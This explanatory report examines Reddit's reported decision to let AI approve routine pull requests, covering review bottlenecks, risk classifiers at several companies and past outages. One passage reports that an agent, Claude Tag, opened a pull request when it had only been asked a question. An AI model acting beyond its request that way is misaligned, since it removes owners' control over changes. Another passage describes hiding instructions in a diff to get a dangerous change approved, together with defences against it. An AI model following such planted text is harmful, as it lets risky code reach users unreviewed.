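# Reddit's decision to let AI approve routine pull requests

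## What did Reddit change in November 2026?

In November 2026 the discussion site Reddit began letting an AI system approve routine changes to the company's code, which until then had needed a human engineer's approval. Software companies keep their code in shared repositories. An engineer who wants to change the code submits a proposed change, called a pull request, for somebody else to check before it joins the code that runs the product. This check is called code review, and many companies' repositories require a reviewer's formal approval before a change can go in. Routine changes are those that Reddit's rules class as low-risk enough to go in without a second person's approval.

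That outline lacks a first-hand source. No announcement by Reddit or news report of the decision has surfaced, so the company's wording, the exact date and the name of the person who announced it are unknown, and the decision itself is unconfirmed. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, wrote to shareholders and spoke on an earnings call that autumn, but the press reported other things. Engadget's *Reddit will force users to log in* covers compulsory logins, falling search traffic and talks with Google, but doesn't mention code.

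On November 23 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, introduced Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests, fix them and approve the ones a team's policy allows. No known source shows that Reddit uses it, although it launched the same month Reddit made its change. The customer in Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) is Carvana, the online car dealer, whose executive praised an agent that works through review feedback but cannot approve anything.

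As far as public sources show, then, Reddit has not disclosed:

- what it counts as routine, and which repositories the change covers
- which tool or model gives the approval
- whether AI also merges the change, that is, adds it to the main codebase
- whether the author must still read the change before it goes in
- how many pull requests AI has approved, and how many of those Reddit later had to undo

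Other companies have published answers to several of these points, but they run different systems under different rules, so their answers cannot substitute for Reddit's.

The decision is also unrelated to Rules Hub, a Reddit tool that uses AI to judge whether posts break a community's rules. Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026) covered Rules Hub in August.

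### From an edit to the live site

Suppose an engineer at a large website notices that a button reads "Sumbit". The engineer makes a branch, a working copy of the codebase where edits affect nobody else, and corrects the spelling in one of its many thousands of files. Comparing the branch with the original produces the diff, which shows the old line marked as removed and the new line marked as added. The diff for this fix is two lines long, but the diff for a new feature can run to thousands.

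Next the engineer opens a pull request. *Beyond vibe coding*, an article by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, defines this as a proposal to merge a set of changes from one branch into another. The pull request shows the diff, gives colleagues a place to discuss it, and keeps a record of the reasons, so an engineer who wonders two years later why the label changed can look it up.

Opening the pull request starts the automated checks, known as continuous integration (CI). Programs build the product with the change in it, run the tests and scan for common mistakes. Even a corrected label can fail these checks. If a test finds the button by its visible text, "Sumbit", correcting the spelling breaks the test. The engineer then has to fix the test too, which increases the diff from two lines to four.

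A colleague then reviews the diff and may leave comments, perhaps that the same misspelling is on the settings page. These comments are advisory. To approve the pull request, the reviewer gives a separate, formal sign-off, which the repository's software records and counts. GitHub, the code-hosting service, built approval into the pull request when it introduced the format in 2008. GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* says that the merge button stayed disabled until at least one other developer had approved, and that this design "hard-wired accountability into modern software". Today a company's administrators set the approval requirement through branch protection rules, which specify what a pull request needs before anyone can merge it. Because the requirement is a setting, a company can let an AI system supply the approval and leave every other step unchanged.

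Anthropic has such an arrangement for the team that builds Claude Code, its coding agent (an AI system that writes and tests code with little supervision). A risk classifier sorts each change into one of three tiers, and a wording correction, such as changing "Sumbit" to "Submit", falls in the lowest. Changes in that tier need no human approval once the automated reviews and security checks pass, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of the company's own description.

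After approval, a person or a program merges the change, often through a merge queue in busy repositories. @IT reports that Anthropic's queue reruns every check on the latest version of the main codebase with the change applied. This catches cases where two pull requests each pass alone but break the product together. For example, a colleague might have merged a new test an hour earlier that also looks for "Sumbit".

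Merged code doesn't reach users until it is deployed, and the delay varies. At Intercom, a maker of customer-service software, code takes an average of 12 minutes to go from merge to production, according to the company's *AI is approving our pull requests*. Anthropic holds Claude Code back for longer. New behavior usually goes to the company's own employees first, and public releases then pass through two channels, one after the other.

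In *Building Architecture for Millions*, a 2025 IBTimes Singapore article, Reddit engineer Igor Bulyga described how the company releases its mobile apps. New versions reach users gradually while automated tests run in the background and the team monitors measurements such as crash rates in real time. Reddit controls the rollout with feature flags, which turn parts of the product on or off without a new release. According to the article, Reddit also tests every change, even small interface adjustments, by showing the old and new versions to randomly chosen groups. These safeguards all act after approval, so in principle they could catch a fault that an AI system let through. However, the article predates the November decision by a year and concerns mobile apps, so it does not show which safeguards now follow an AI approval at Reddit.

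If the corrected label causes a problem, such as making the button overflow on small phones, an engineer reverts it with a new change that restores the old lines. If a feature flag controls the new behavior, switching it off is even faster. Companies that let AI approve changes rely heavily on being able to undo them. They track the revert rate, the share of merged changes they later undo, as a sign of whether too many bad changes are getting through review.

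Reddit's own engineers have described the limits of reverting. On November 20, 2024, a production incident (a fault that disturbs the live service) disabled one of the company's server clusters and, within minutes, half of the computing capacity that served the site. At the peak, about half of all requests across the site ended in errors. The first alerts reached engineers within 60 seconds, and they opened an incident at 20:22 UTC, two minutes after the trouble began. But simple commands to the cluster no longer worked, and its measurements and logs were gone. Changing a button label could not cause such a failure, but the case shows that a fast undo depends on controls that a severe fault can disable, so it matters which changes a company treats as routine.

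### Commenting, approving and merging

An AI system can have very different powers in this sequence, and news reports tend not to distinguish them. The difference matters a lot to a company working out what authority it has handed over. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* says the service decides, under a team's policies, "whether to merge the change", while Anthropic's announcement refers to approving. Help Net Security's account of the launch says permission to merge depends on the developer's own permissions and the repository's branch rules.

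Commenting is the weakest power an AI reviewer can have. When Anthropic first offered its AI reviewer to customers, it limited the tool to commenting, writing in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that "It won't approve PRs". Anthropic reports that the share of its own pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it began using the tool, while people still made the approval decisions.

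An AI reviewer's comments can still block a merge if the team's rules allow it. On the Claude Code team, an open finding does so until somebody fixes the problem or closes the discussion with a reason. That amounts to giving the AI a veto, which is much safer than letting it approve changes, because a mistaken objection to the button label wastes a few minutes of the engineer's time, while a mistaken approval sends a fault on towards users without any colleague having looked at it.

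Some products can give either an opinion or a sign-off, depending on their settings. Since September 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), every review by Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, has included an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. This assessment counts as a sign-off only if administrators authorize Copilot to approve pull requests, which they can do for a whole enterprise, one organization or a single repository. The option is off by default. Claude Approvals, the part of Claude Ship that signs off on changes, has an observe-only mode in which it reports the decisions it would have made. Anthropic advises most customers to start in this mode and, as ITPro notes, warns that the tool "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues".

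Reddit's decision concerns approval itself. A repository can require an AI system's approval in addition to a person's, which keeps the human check, or accept the AI's approval in place of a person's. From here on, "AI approval" means the second arrangement, because only that one removes the human check. PyTorch, an open-source machine learning library, recently adopted a system of this general type called GreenLight. It lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from the project's own maintainers, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

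The case for letting AI approve pull requests rests on a distinction between alignment, which is agreement on what to build and how, and verification, which is confirmation that the result works. The web-hosting company Vercel draws this distinction in *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. It argues that most changes in a mature codebase like its own need only verification, and that AI handles verification well. The spelling correction fits that description. But the number of lines in a diff is a poor guide to whether a person should see it. A change from "Submit" to "Post" is the same size as the spelling correction but fits the description less well, because somebody has to decide that "Post" is the better word.

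Merging a change is a further step after approving it. Meta's RADAR, the system on which GreenLight is based, merges low-risk changes itself after safety checks, a risk score and a review by a language model. (Meta calls a proposed change a "diff" and merging it "landing".) *mergedog* (ezyang, 2026) describes a smaller PyTorch tool that takes a pull request that has already been approved, waits for the automated checks, works out which failures are real and repairs the simple ones. It then leaves a person to type the merge command. The tool also presses a button marked "Approve CI workflows", which allows the checks to run on an outside contributor's code but does not approve the code itself.

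An AI with no permission to merge can still trigger a merge by approving a pull request. GitHub's auto-merge feature completes a merge once a pull request has met every condition, so the AI's approval sets off the merge if it is the last condition outstanding. Spargo reports in *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code* that Anthropic's documentation provides for merging this way or through a merge queue. Deployment may be automatic too. At Intercom's average pace, a label would be live 12 minutes after it was merged, and a person would have no reason to look at it unless something went wrong. If a human has to do the merging, somebody can still stop the change after the AI approves it. Knowing which arrangement Reddit has chosen would tell an outsider more about its exposure than knowing which model it uses.

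The author's role is also unclear. "No second person" could still mean that one person was involved, who may have written the change, read it closely or barely glanced at it. Spargo reports that organizations using Claude Approvals can choose whether the author counts towards the human approvals their policy requires. The Claude Code team says it wants most of its pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. The author can also be an AI agent. Help Net Security describes a case in which a misleading page of Anthropic's documentation had confused a customer, and a product manager asked an agent, Claude Tag, whether a fix was already under way. Although it had only been asked a question, the agent opened a pull request to correct the page. The AI reviewer found no reason to block it, a documentation reviewer signed off, Claude Approvals passed it, and the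 correction merged that evening.

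## Why had code review become the slow step?

In March 2026, eight months before the change, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said on the podcast Sourcery, "Our bottleneck at Reddit right now is actually code review." He explained that AI let the company produce a great deal of code that it still had to review and deploy. He made the remark in passing; according to the episode page, Sourcery's *Why Reddit Is Winning the AI Era* (2026), the interview marked two years since Reddit's stock market listing and dealt mostly with advertising, data licensing and bots.

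Huffman, who has programmed since childhood, said that models released in December had completely changed his habits. Mint reports that he had neither read nor written a line of code since then, yet felt he had produced far more. He thought AI made Reddit's engineers "50%, 100% or even 10x more productive", a range so wide that it is better read as an impression than a measurement. He named no coding agent and did not say how long reviews took or how large the backlog was. He said Reddit would use the extra capacity to build more rather than cut engineers, which implies that the number of changes needing review would keep growing.

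Reddit also sought a senior engineering manager to lead teams working on code review, infrastructure for agents and "safe agent workflows", according to an undated job advertisement that the site Jobverse reposted. The manager would help define measures such as review turnaround, the load of AI-assisted pull requests and the share of changes that cause failures. The advertisement doesn't mention AI approval or what share of Reddit's code comes from agents.

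### How the backlog grows

Suppose a company's engineers open 100 pull requests a day and can review 100 a day. Coding agents then raise the number opened to 125. Reviewers still finish 100, so the backlog grows by 25 a day and reaches 500 after four working weeks. A new pull request would then wait five working days for review, even though no reviewer has slowed down.

This assumes that each change takes as long to review as before. If agents' changes are longer and each takes 25% more time to review, the same people finish only 80 a day and the backlog grows by 45 a day. No company lets that continue for a year, so managers move people into reviewing, reviewers read less carefully, authors abandon changes, or some changes go in unread.

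*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) explains the effect with Goldratt's theory of constraints, which holds that speeding up one step of a process does not speed up the whole if a different step is the slowest. Writing and testing code is roughly 25–35% of the work of making software, according to the same paper, so even if AI did that part instantly, at least 65% of the work would remain. In June 2026, agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month, according to GitHub figures cited in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026).

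### Faster coding without more finished software

The broadest evidence comes from Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University. They used data from Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. The data cover more than 700,000 employees at over 700 software firms between 2021 and March 2026, and include 300 million work events, such as pull requests and commits (saved sets of edits).

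TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard* describes how Chen and Stratton worked out when each firm adopted AI coding tools, then compared the changes at firms that adopted at different times. This design, known as difference-in-differences, cancels out trends that affect all firms alike. It can't rule out the effects of other changes a firm made at the same time, such as reorganizing its teams.

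These are the average changes after firms adopted coding agents, as reported by TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* and UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% |
| Commits | +20% |
| Pull requests | +23% |
| Average time from opening a pull request to merging it | +49% (7.03 to 10.48 days) |
| Comments per pull request | +35% |
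| Share of pull requests sent back for changes | Nearly doubled |
| Share of employees who review code | +14% |
| Rate of completing tasks and larger features | No statistically significant change |

Volume alone probably doesn't explain the longer times. There were 23% more pull requests and about 14% more reviewers, so each reviewer had only around 8% more to handle, assuming total staff numbers stayed level. Even a small excess can create a long queue, but the share of pull requests sent back also nearly doubled, which suggests that each change took more work. Some of the extra 3.45 days will have been spent on authors' corrections.

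The last row, "no statistically significant change," is harder to interpret because there may have been a gain too small or too uneven to detect, and review may not be what held features back. Jellyfish, writing about an earlier version of the study with a smaller sample, suggested that engineers might be spending the time they saved on testing or cleaning up old code, or that the benefits might take longer to appear. Chen and Stratton, however, blame constraints later in the process, particularly review. They also expect the bottleneck to shrink if AI-written code improves enough to need less checking, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026). Their data, which end in March 2026, showed no such improvement, but coding models have advanced quickly since.

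In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar gap using data from GitHub. Developers whose agents worked alongside them in real time produced 741% more lines of code and 65% more pull requests but only 20% more releases, according to IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*. The researchers attribute the gap to "human bottlenecks" and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. A value that low means AI cannot easily replace the human part of the work, so extra AI output achieves little unless human effort grows too. However, these bottlenecks include more than code review.

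### One company under pressure

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows what one company did once its reviewers fell behind, which averages over hundreds of firms don't show. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company, which they do not name, sells software to other businesses and does not limit its engineers' spending on AI tools. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

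By the tenth month, the company's volume of pull requests had reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%.

The remaining human reviews also included comments less often. The share of pull requests on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while approvals without comment held steady at around half. Late in the period, the company began letting AI approve some changes automatically.

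Delays fell in 2026, and He and colleagues traced this to the company sending a smaller share of its changes through careful human review. They looked at the time from first commit to merge that the slowest tenth of pull requests exceeded. Across all merged pull requests, this peaked near 66 hours and then fell. For pull requests that received a human review with comments, it peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge.

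The revert rate declined slightly, and engineers were not disproportionately busy with bug fixes after merging AI-written changes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in code quality, but they warn that these measures miss production incidents, undetected defects and code that is hard to maintain. The study also covers only one company, with an unusually generous budget and strong enthusiasm for AI, so the speed of the shift may not be typical.

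Human review has thinned elsewhere, though. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI projects on GitHub. Among pull requests without signs of AI use, the share that had a human review stayed at about 80% from early 2024. But by June 2026, the number of comments human reviewers wrote per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of the early-2024 rate on those pull requests and 36% on the ones that used AI. A company that counts only the number of changes reviewed would miss this decline.

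In *The Pulse*, an issue of the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, Gergely reports hearing from engineers that some reviewers now approve a change whenever the AI reviewer has no real comments, while colleagues who still read everything feel overloaded. These accounts are anecdotal, but they fit the figures on silent approvals. If a reviewer was already approving changes on the AI's word, switching to AI approval loses little scrutiny, although it does remove somebody who could have objected.

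### How long agents' changes wait

The *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* from LinearB, which sells tools for measuring and managing software development, draws on 8.1 million pull requests from 4,813 teams. A table in LinearB's *engineering benchmarks and research* shows that a quarter of agents' pull requests waited more than 17.6 hours for a reviewer to pick them up. The equivalent figure was 8.3 hours for changes that people wrote with AI assistance and 3.4 hours for changes written without AI. Once a reviewer started, AI-generated pull requests went through review twice as fast, according to LinearB.

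LinearB has a commercial reason to publicize this problem. Its new product, Agentic Studio, gives agents information about a codebase's history, its owners and the risks of a change, according to ETN, a Finnish electronics magazine. The figures are also correlational, as LinearB acknowledges. The typical pull request from an agent in its data was 89 lines long, against 26 for one written without AI, and reviewers may put off long changes whoever wrote them. ETN also reports another possible reason from LinearB's research, which is that an agent's change may have no clear owner to push for its review.

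In the Carnegie Mellon and Stanford study, He and colleagues found a much smaller gap than LinearB's fivefold difference. After they adjusted for author, month and size, AI-written pull requests waited about 15% longer for a first human review, then took about 20% longer to go from that review to a merge. The two datasets define AI-written changes differently, so they aren't directly comparable, but LinearB's figure shouldn't be taken as the delay caused by AI authorship alone.

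### What else a company could do

Besides using AI approval, companies could relieve the queue in other ways, such as asking for smaller changes, which are easier to understand and undo. Boonstra (2026), a software engineer at Google, describes an enormous pull request that came out of days of AI-assisted work on one feature. Saoud Khalifah, who runs the AI verification startup Ciphero, said in IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy* that a person could need weeks to review the thousands of lines an agent tends to change. But splitting up such a change doesn't reduce the total amount of code to read. Each piece needs its own run of the automated checks, and a reviewer who sees one piece at a time can miss how the pieces fit together. Agents are also currently making pull requests larger. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35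 lines to 61.

Better tests would let reviewers spend less time confirming that code works. But Gergely points out that it is hard to know how much testing is enough, and whether new tests exercise the behavior they are supposed to. Tests also take computing time, and more code means more runs. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* reports that Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, said in a June 2026 talk that verification, code review and security had replaced writing code as her team's bottlenecks, and singled out the automated checks. A company that relies more on tests may therefore have to wait for test machines next.

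Adding reviewers is the most direct remedy, and firms in the Harvard study did it, but it uses up some of the time AI was meant to save. In the example above, if a review takes half an hour, the 25 extra pull requests need 12.5 hours of reviewing a day, or most of two engineers' working time. Hiring doesn't fully solve this, because new engineers use agents too and add to the queue they help clear. They also need time to learn a codebase before they can review it well, whereas an agent can help them write code for it almost at once.

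A company could instead make fewer changes. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* recommends using written specifications to restrict what AI generates, so that reviewers receive less code with fewer defects. Writing the specifications takes time, and some changes never get made. That looks like a real sacrifice for Reddit, which wants to use AI to build more, but the Harvard results suggest Reddit might lose less than it seems. If 23% more pull requests bring no measurable increase in finished features, some of the extra changes may not be worth reviewing. Alternatively, they may be valuable but stuck, in which case limiting them would make the loss permanent.

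AI approval avoids most of these drawbacks because it adds capacity without taking engineers' time. In the example, if AI could approve 25 of the 125 daily pull requests, the backlog would in theory stop growing. But people tend to review routine changes fastest, so handing over a fifth of the pull requests frees much less than a fifth of reviewers' time. Routine changes may also be increasing more slowly than other work. He and colleagues estimate that, by April 2026, AI use had multiplied each developer's output of bug fixes by 2.6, of new features by 2.1, and of maintenance work, such as updating dependencies and documentation, by 1.9. If Reddit's queue grew in the same way, engineers would still have to do most of the hard reviewing after AI took over the simplest changes.

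## How does a system decide that a change is routine?

Before AI can approve a pull request, the company's software has to check that AI is allowed to approve it. The software does this with a risk classifier, which can be a set of fixed rules, a model or both. The examples below come from several companies other than Reddit that have published their classifiers in enough detail to compare.

### Fixed rules

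Ona, which sells a platform for running coding agents, began by watching its own engineers. For two weeks it tracked which pull requests its AI reviewer had read and a human reviewer had then approved without adding anything. They were small, passed their tests and stayed away from sensitive parts of the code. Stark (2026), in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*, sets out the policy that came of this. AI may approve a change only if it alters fewer than 1,000 lines and touches none of the following:

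- protobuf files, which define the format of messages that programs exchange
- database migrations, which alter the structure of stored data
- infrastructure or CI configuration
- the logic that decides who can log in and what they may do
- audit logging or monitoring

A change that fails any one condition goes to a person. Faults in any of the five subjects tend to be expensive, hard to notice or hard to undo. Reverting a bad migration doesn't bring back the data it deleted, and a broken monitor can hide every other fault.

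At Ona, an AI agent applies the conditions for classifying a change as low-risk. Engineers cannot declare their own changes low-risk, because that would tempt them to game the system. The rules are fixed, but applying them still takes some judgment. For example, deciding whether an edit alters login logic requires understanding the edit, which is harder than counting its lines. Ona therefore treats a switch to a different AI model as a material change to the policy.

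The agent gave its first approval on March 13, 2026. Over the next four weeks, the median wait for a first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes, and the number of merged pull requests rose from 1,316 to 4,149, while the number of contributors rose from 39 to 43. A person still presses the merge button. Ona changed how it assigns reviewers at the same time, so AI approval may not be the only cause of these changes. Stark gives no revert rate or count of incidents, so the figures don't show whether the policy was safe.

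PostHog, which makes software for analyzing how people use a product, relies more on mechanical checks. Its approval agent, StampHog, runs when an engineer adds a label to a pull request. According to PostHog's *Stop being the code review bottleneck*, the change must have no merge conflicts or outstanding requests for changes, and be under 500 lines and 20 files. It must also contain no words from a deny-list of subjects that AI may never approve, such as authentication, billing, public APIs (the interfaces that customers' programs depend on) and secrets such as passwords. PostHog also mentioned security and privacy in a reply to readers. A language model then checks for serious faults. It can only block changes that pass the rules, so even a mistaken or manipulated model can't approve a change that fails them.

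Matching words is crude, though. Fixing the typo "Sumbit" on a billing page would presumably need human review, while an edit that miscalculates a discount might avoid review because it doesn't contain the word "billing".

StampHog approves 20% of PostHog's pull requests for about $300 a month in model costs, according to PostHog's *10,000 PRs a month is easy*. The newsletter article puts the share at about one in three for the main repository. Reverts made up 0.2% of all merged pull requests in June 2026, up from 0.1% in May 2025. These revert rates are based on pull request titles and include human-approved pull requests, so they don't show how often StampHog's approvals were reverted.

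To design StampHog, PostHog studied which past pull requests people had approved without asking for changes, how safe each area of the code was to change, and how well the author knew it. A reader of the newsletter asked whether the agent just repeats old rubber-stamping. The question applies to Ona too, because an approval without comment can mean that the change was fine or that nobody really looked, and a policy based on such approvals has the same uncertainty. A third method avoids this by scoring each change on the outcomes of similar past changes. Meta's RADAR, which InfoQ describes, includes a risk score of this general kind among its checks.

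### A language model as classifier

A language model can detect risks that a list of words would miss. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes how Vercel built a classifier on Google's Gemini model and tried it on one of its largest repositories, which holds the company's marketing site, documentation, sign-up flow and dashboards. Engineers open more than 400 pull requests a week there. Each one used to need a person's approval and took an average of 29 hours to merge once it was ready for review. Yet reviewers had approved over half of them without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes.

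The classifier reads the diff, title and description of each pull request and labels it HIGH or LOW. HIGH covers authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure. LOW covers styling, tests, documentation, refactors (rearrangements of code that shouldn't alter what it does) and features behind a switched-off flag.

The model must first quote lines from the diff as evidence, then give its reasoning and list the changes, and finally name the risk level. Language models generate text in order, so putting the label last lets the model base it on the evidence instead of guessing a label and then justifying it. The quotations also tie the label to the code, so a pull request titled "Fix typo" that changes a login check should be labeled according to the login change.

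Any change that touches 100 or more files, or any file with designated owners, counts as HIGH regardless of the model's rating.

Vercel tuned the classifier to overrate risk, reasoning that a false HIGH costs one unnecessary review while a false LOW sends risky code out unread. The share of changes it labels HIGH varies enormously by type:

| Type of change | Labeled HIGH |
|---|---|
| Data integrity | 93% |
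| Security | 92% |
| Documentation | 0.4% |
| Styling | 0.2% |

Those are good rates for a screening tool, but they mean that about one security change in twelve gets a LOW label. The rule on designated owners would catch some of these. The model also defaults to LOW when it finds no evidence of risk in the diff, which makes the system less cautious.

Framer, which makes a website builder, chose the opposite default. Its classifier must write one sentence each on whether the change could fail silently, whether anybody would notice, and any subtle behavior. It must also look for reasons the change might be riskier than it seems, and it raises the risk by one level if any answer is weak or unclear. *Cursor's Automated PR approval system at Framer* explains that Framer added these instructions after the agent kept approving changes and then withdrawing its approval.

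Vercel introduced its system in three phases. In the first, the classifier labeled every pull request but the labels had no effect, and the team spent about three weeks adjusting the classifier's instructions. In the second, the classifier posted its label and reasoning where engineers could dispute them. In the third, a LOW label counted as an approval, although engineers could still ask a colleague for a review. Vercel had decided in advance to stop if the revert rate passed 5.1%, three times its usual level, if deployment rollbacks rose similarly, or if the team turned against the system.

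Vercel's agent now reviews and merges 58% of the repository's pull requests without a human reviewer, and the average time to merge has fallen to 10.9 hours. During the experiment, 671 changes rated LOW skipped review, and Vercel reverted none of them. Humans reviewed another 513 anyway, and Vercel reverted two of those. Reviewers' load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and large changes rated HIGH got their first review in 9 hours instead of 24.7. The share of reviews on HIGH changes that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%.

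Phamous and colleagues conclude that skipping review made no measurable difference. Their numbers support this, but engineers chose which LOW changes to have reviewed instead of assigning them at random, which weakens the comparison. If they asked for help with the changes that worried them, the reviewed group was already riskier, and its low revert rate might be partly due to the reviewers. The result supports letting engineers opt out of review for changes they feel sure about, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen if nobody could opt in. The revert rate is also a narrow measure of harm, since it leaves out faults that nobody noticed and faults that engineers fixed with a further change.

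The classifier also reads text supplied by whoever wants the approval, so an attacker could hide instructions to the model in the diff. Vercel removes invisible characters, gives the model no tools, accepts only the two labels as answers and never lets AI approve changes from untrusted authors. An attacker would more likely try to get a LOW label for a dangerous change, which is worse than the worst case Phamous and colleagues give, in which one low-risk pull request is approved automatically. If the attack succeeded, the main protection left would be the two rules that override the model.

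### When is skipping review worth it?

The team behind Claude Code, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, calls "did a human read the code?" an imprecise proxy for what could go wrong and which check would catch it. That question has a simple quantitative form. Let p be the chance that a change contains a fault that only the human reviewer would have caught, L the cost of that fault if it goes out, and C the cost of the review, including the author's wait. Skipping the review makes sense when

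p × L < C

Suppose a review costs $60 and a fault would cost $20,000, both invented figures. Skipping the review then saves money on average if p is below 60/20,000, which is 0.3%, or three changes in a thousand. If a fault would cost $2 million, the limit drops to 0.003%, or three in 100,000.

p covers only faults that a human reviewer would catch and that the automated checks and the AI reviewer would miss, so it isn't the overall chance of a fault. For example, the only rollback in Vercel's experiment that involved an incident came from a change to how the site redirects visitors. The classifier had labeled the change HIGH, and a person had read and approved it. That fault doesn't count towards p, however serious it was, because the human reviewer missed it.

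From 671 changes with no reverts, Phamous and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval for p that extends up to 0.6%. That is low enough to skip review of a stylesheet edit that could do $200 of damage, because a $60 review isn't worth its cost until p reaches 30%. It isn't quite low enough for the $20,000 fault, where the threshold is 0.3%. Lowering the upper end of the interval to 0.3% would take about 1,280 changes without a revert, and lowering it to 0.003% would take about 128,000. At roughly 230 AI-approved changes a week, Vercel would need more than ten years to reach 128,000.

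So a company can't show by counting that AI approval is safe for changes that could do severe damage. It has to exclude those changes by estimating L, which is easier to guess from the subject of a change than p is. That is probably why all these systems contain some version of the same list. Anthropic's risk tiers follow the same logic. Spargo reports that they require zero, one or two human reviewers, depending on the group a change falls in.

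L also depends on how easily a company can undo the change. *Code Review*, an internal guide from Langfuse, which makes tools for monitoring AI applications, sorts changes on this basis alone. Engineers may merge a reversible change, or "two-way door", without review as long as they watch for trouble afterwards. A "one-way door", such as a database migration or a change to the public API, goes to a named reviewer. Langfuse lets the author decide which kind a change is, which Ona forbids.

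### Reddit's own outages as test cases

According to Reddit's engineers, a seemingly simple rollout caused the outage of November 20, 2024, which disabled half of the site's computing capacity. The company's status page classified the incident as minor, and Pingoru's *Reddit incident* (2024) records a fix at 00:35 UTC, just under four hours after the page first reported trouble. Would the rules above have sent that rollout to a person for review?

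A size limit probably wouldn't have caught the rollout if the change was as simple as it seemed. The deny-list subjects that PostHog names don't include infrastructure. Ona and Vercel do send infrastructure changes to a person, so their rules would have caught the rollout if the classifier had labeled it an infrastructure change. The classifier would probably do that for a change to a server cluster's settings. It is less certain to do so for a new version of an ordinary program that puts a heavy load on the cluster, because the danger would lie in how the program behaves at full scale, which the diff might not show.

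An outage at OpenAI three weeks later was of this kind. iximiuz Labs' *Incident file — locked out of the control plane (OpenAI, 2024)* describes how OpenAI rolled out telemetry, software that collects measurements, across all its machines. The new software overwhelmed the servers that control each cluster. Stored network addresses kept everything working for a while, which hid the damage until the rollout had reached every cluster. By then the overload prevented engineers from getting in to fix it. Ona's conditions would have sent this change to a person for review because it involved both infrastructure and monitoring. But according to ahmet.im's *openai kubernetes incident*, an engineer's analysis, the rollout was only the trigger, and the underlying problem was that running programs depended on the control servers to find one another. A reviewer would have had to know about that dependency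 already to have reason to object.

Reddit went down again on November 21, 2024. It told users that an update from that week was the likely cause and that it had rolled the update back, according to The Washington Times (2024). Nobody outside Reddit can say how a classifier would have labeled the update without knowing what it contained.

Reddit's outage of March 14, 2023, lasted 314 minutes, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Interesting Learnings from Outages*. It happened while Reddit was upgrading Kubernetes, the software that decides which machine in a cluster runs each program, on its oldest cluster. iximiuz Labs' *Incident file — the Pi-Day outage (Reddit, 2023)* calls this a routine upgrade. The new version renamed a label that Reddit's network configuration used to find the machines that share routing information. After the upgrade, the configuration matched no machines, and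 networking failed across the whole cluster.

Here "routine" meant that engineers made this kind of change regularly, not that it was safe. A classifier that judged changes by their form could easily have made the same mistake. Stark gives updating a dependency (outside software that a product relies on) as an example of a change that needs little human attention, and a Kubernetes upgrade can look much the same in a diff, where a new version number replaces an old one. Rules on infrastructure would still have sent the upgrade to a person.

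But the reviewer would have had little evidence of the problem. The fault came from a change inside somebody else's software combined with a configuration Reddit had written years before, and a diff of the upgrade might have shown neither. An engineer who had set up that cluster might have remembered the configuration, but most others would have approved the upgrade. A trial upgrade on a faithful copy of the cluster would have been a far better check than having a human or an AI read the diff.

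Human review can still be worthwhile even if the reviewer will almost certainly miss the problem. If an outage cost $2 million, an invented figure, a $60 review would pay for itself if it had more than a 3-in-100,000 chance of preventing the outage. The outages of March 14, 2023 and November 20, 2024 therefore support excluding infrastructure changes from AI approval, although neither gives much reason to think that a person's approval would have made the change safe.

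### Small changes and split changes

Most of these systems limit the size of a change, but the limits differ a lot. Ona allows up to 1,000 lines and PostHog up to 500, while Vercel counts files instead. The median pull request at the company studied by He et al. was 61 lines long, so most changes there would meet any of these limits.

The size of a change is a poor guide to its danger, as the renamed label shows. *How adding Kubernetes label selectors caused an outage in Grafana Cloud Logs* describes a similar accident at Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. A change to labels directed all incoming data to a tenth of the servers meant to receive it. Those servers ran out of memory and kept restarting, which prevented the rollout from bringing up the rest. *Kubernetes Failure Stories*, a public list of such accidents on k8s.af, includes a global outage at the travel search site Skyscanner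 caused by a couple of characters.

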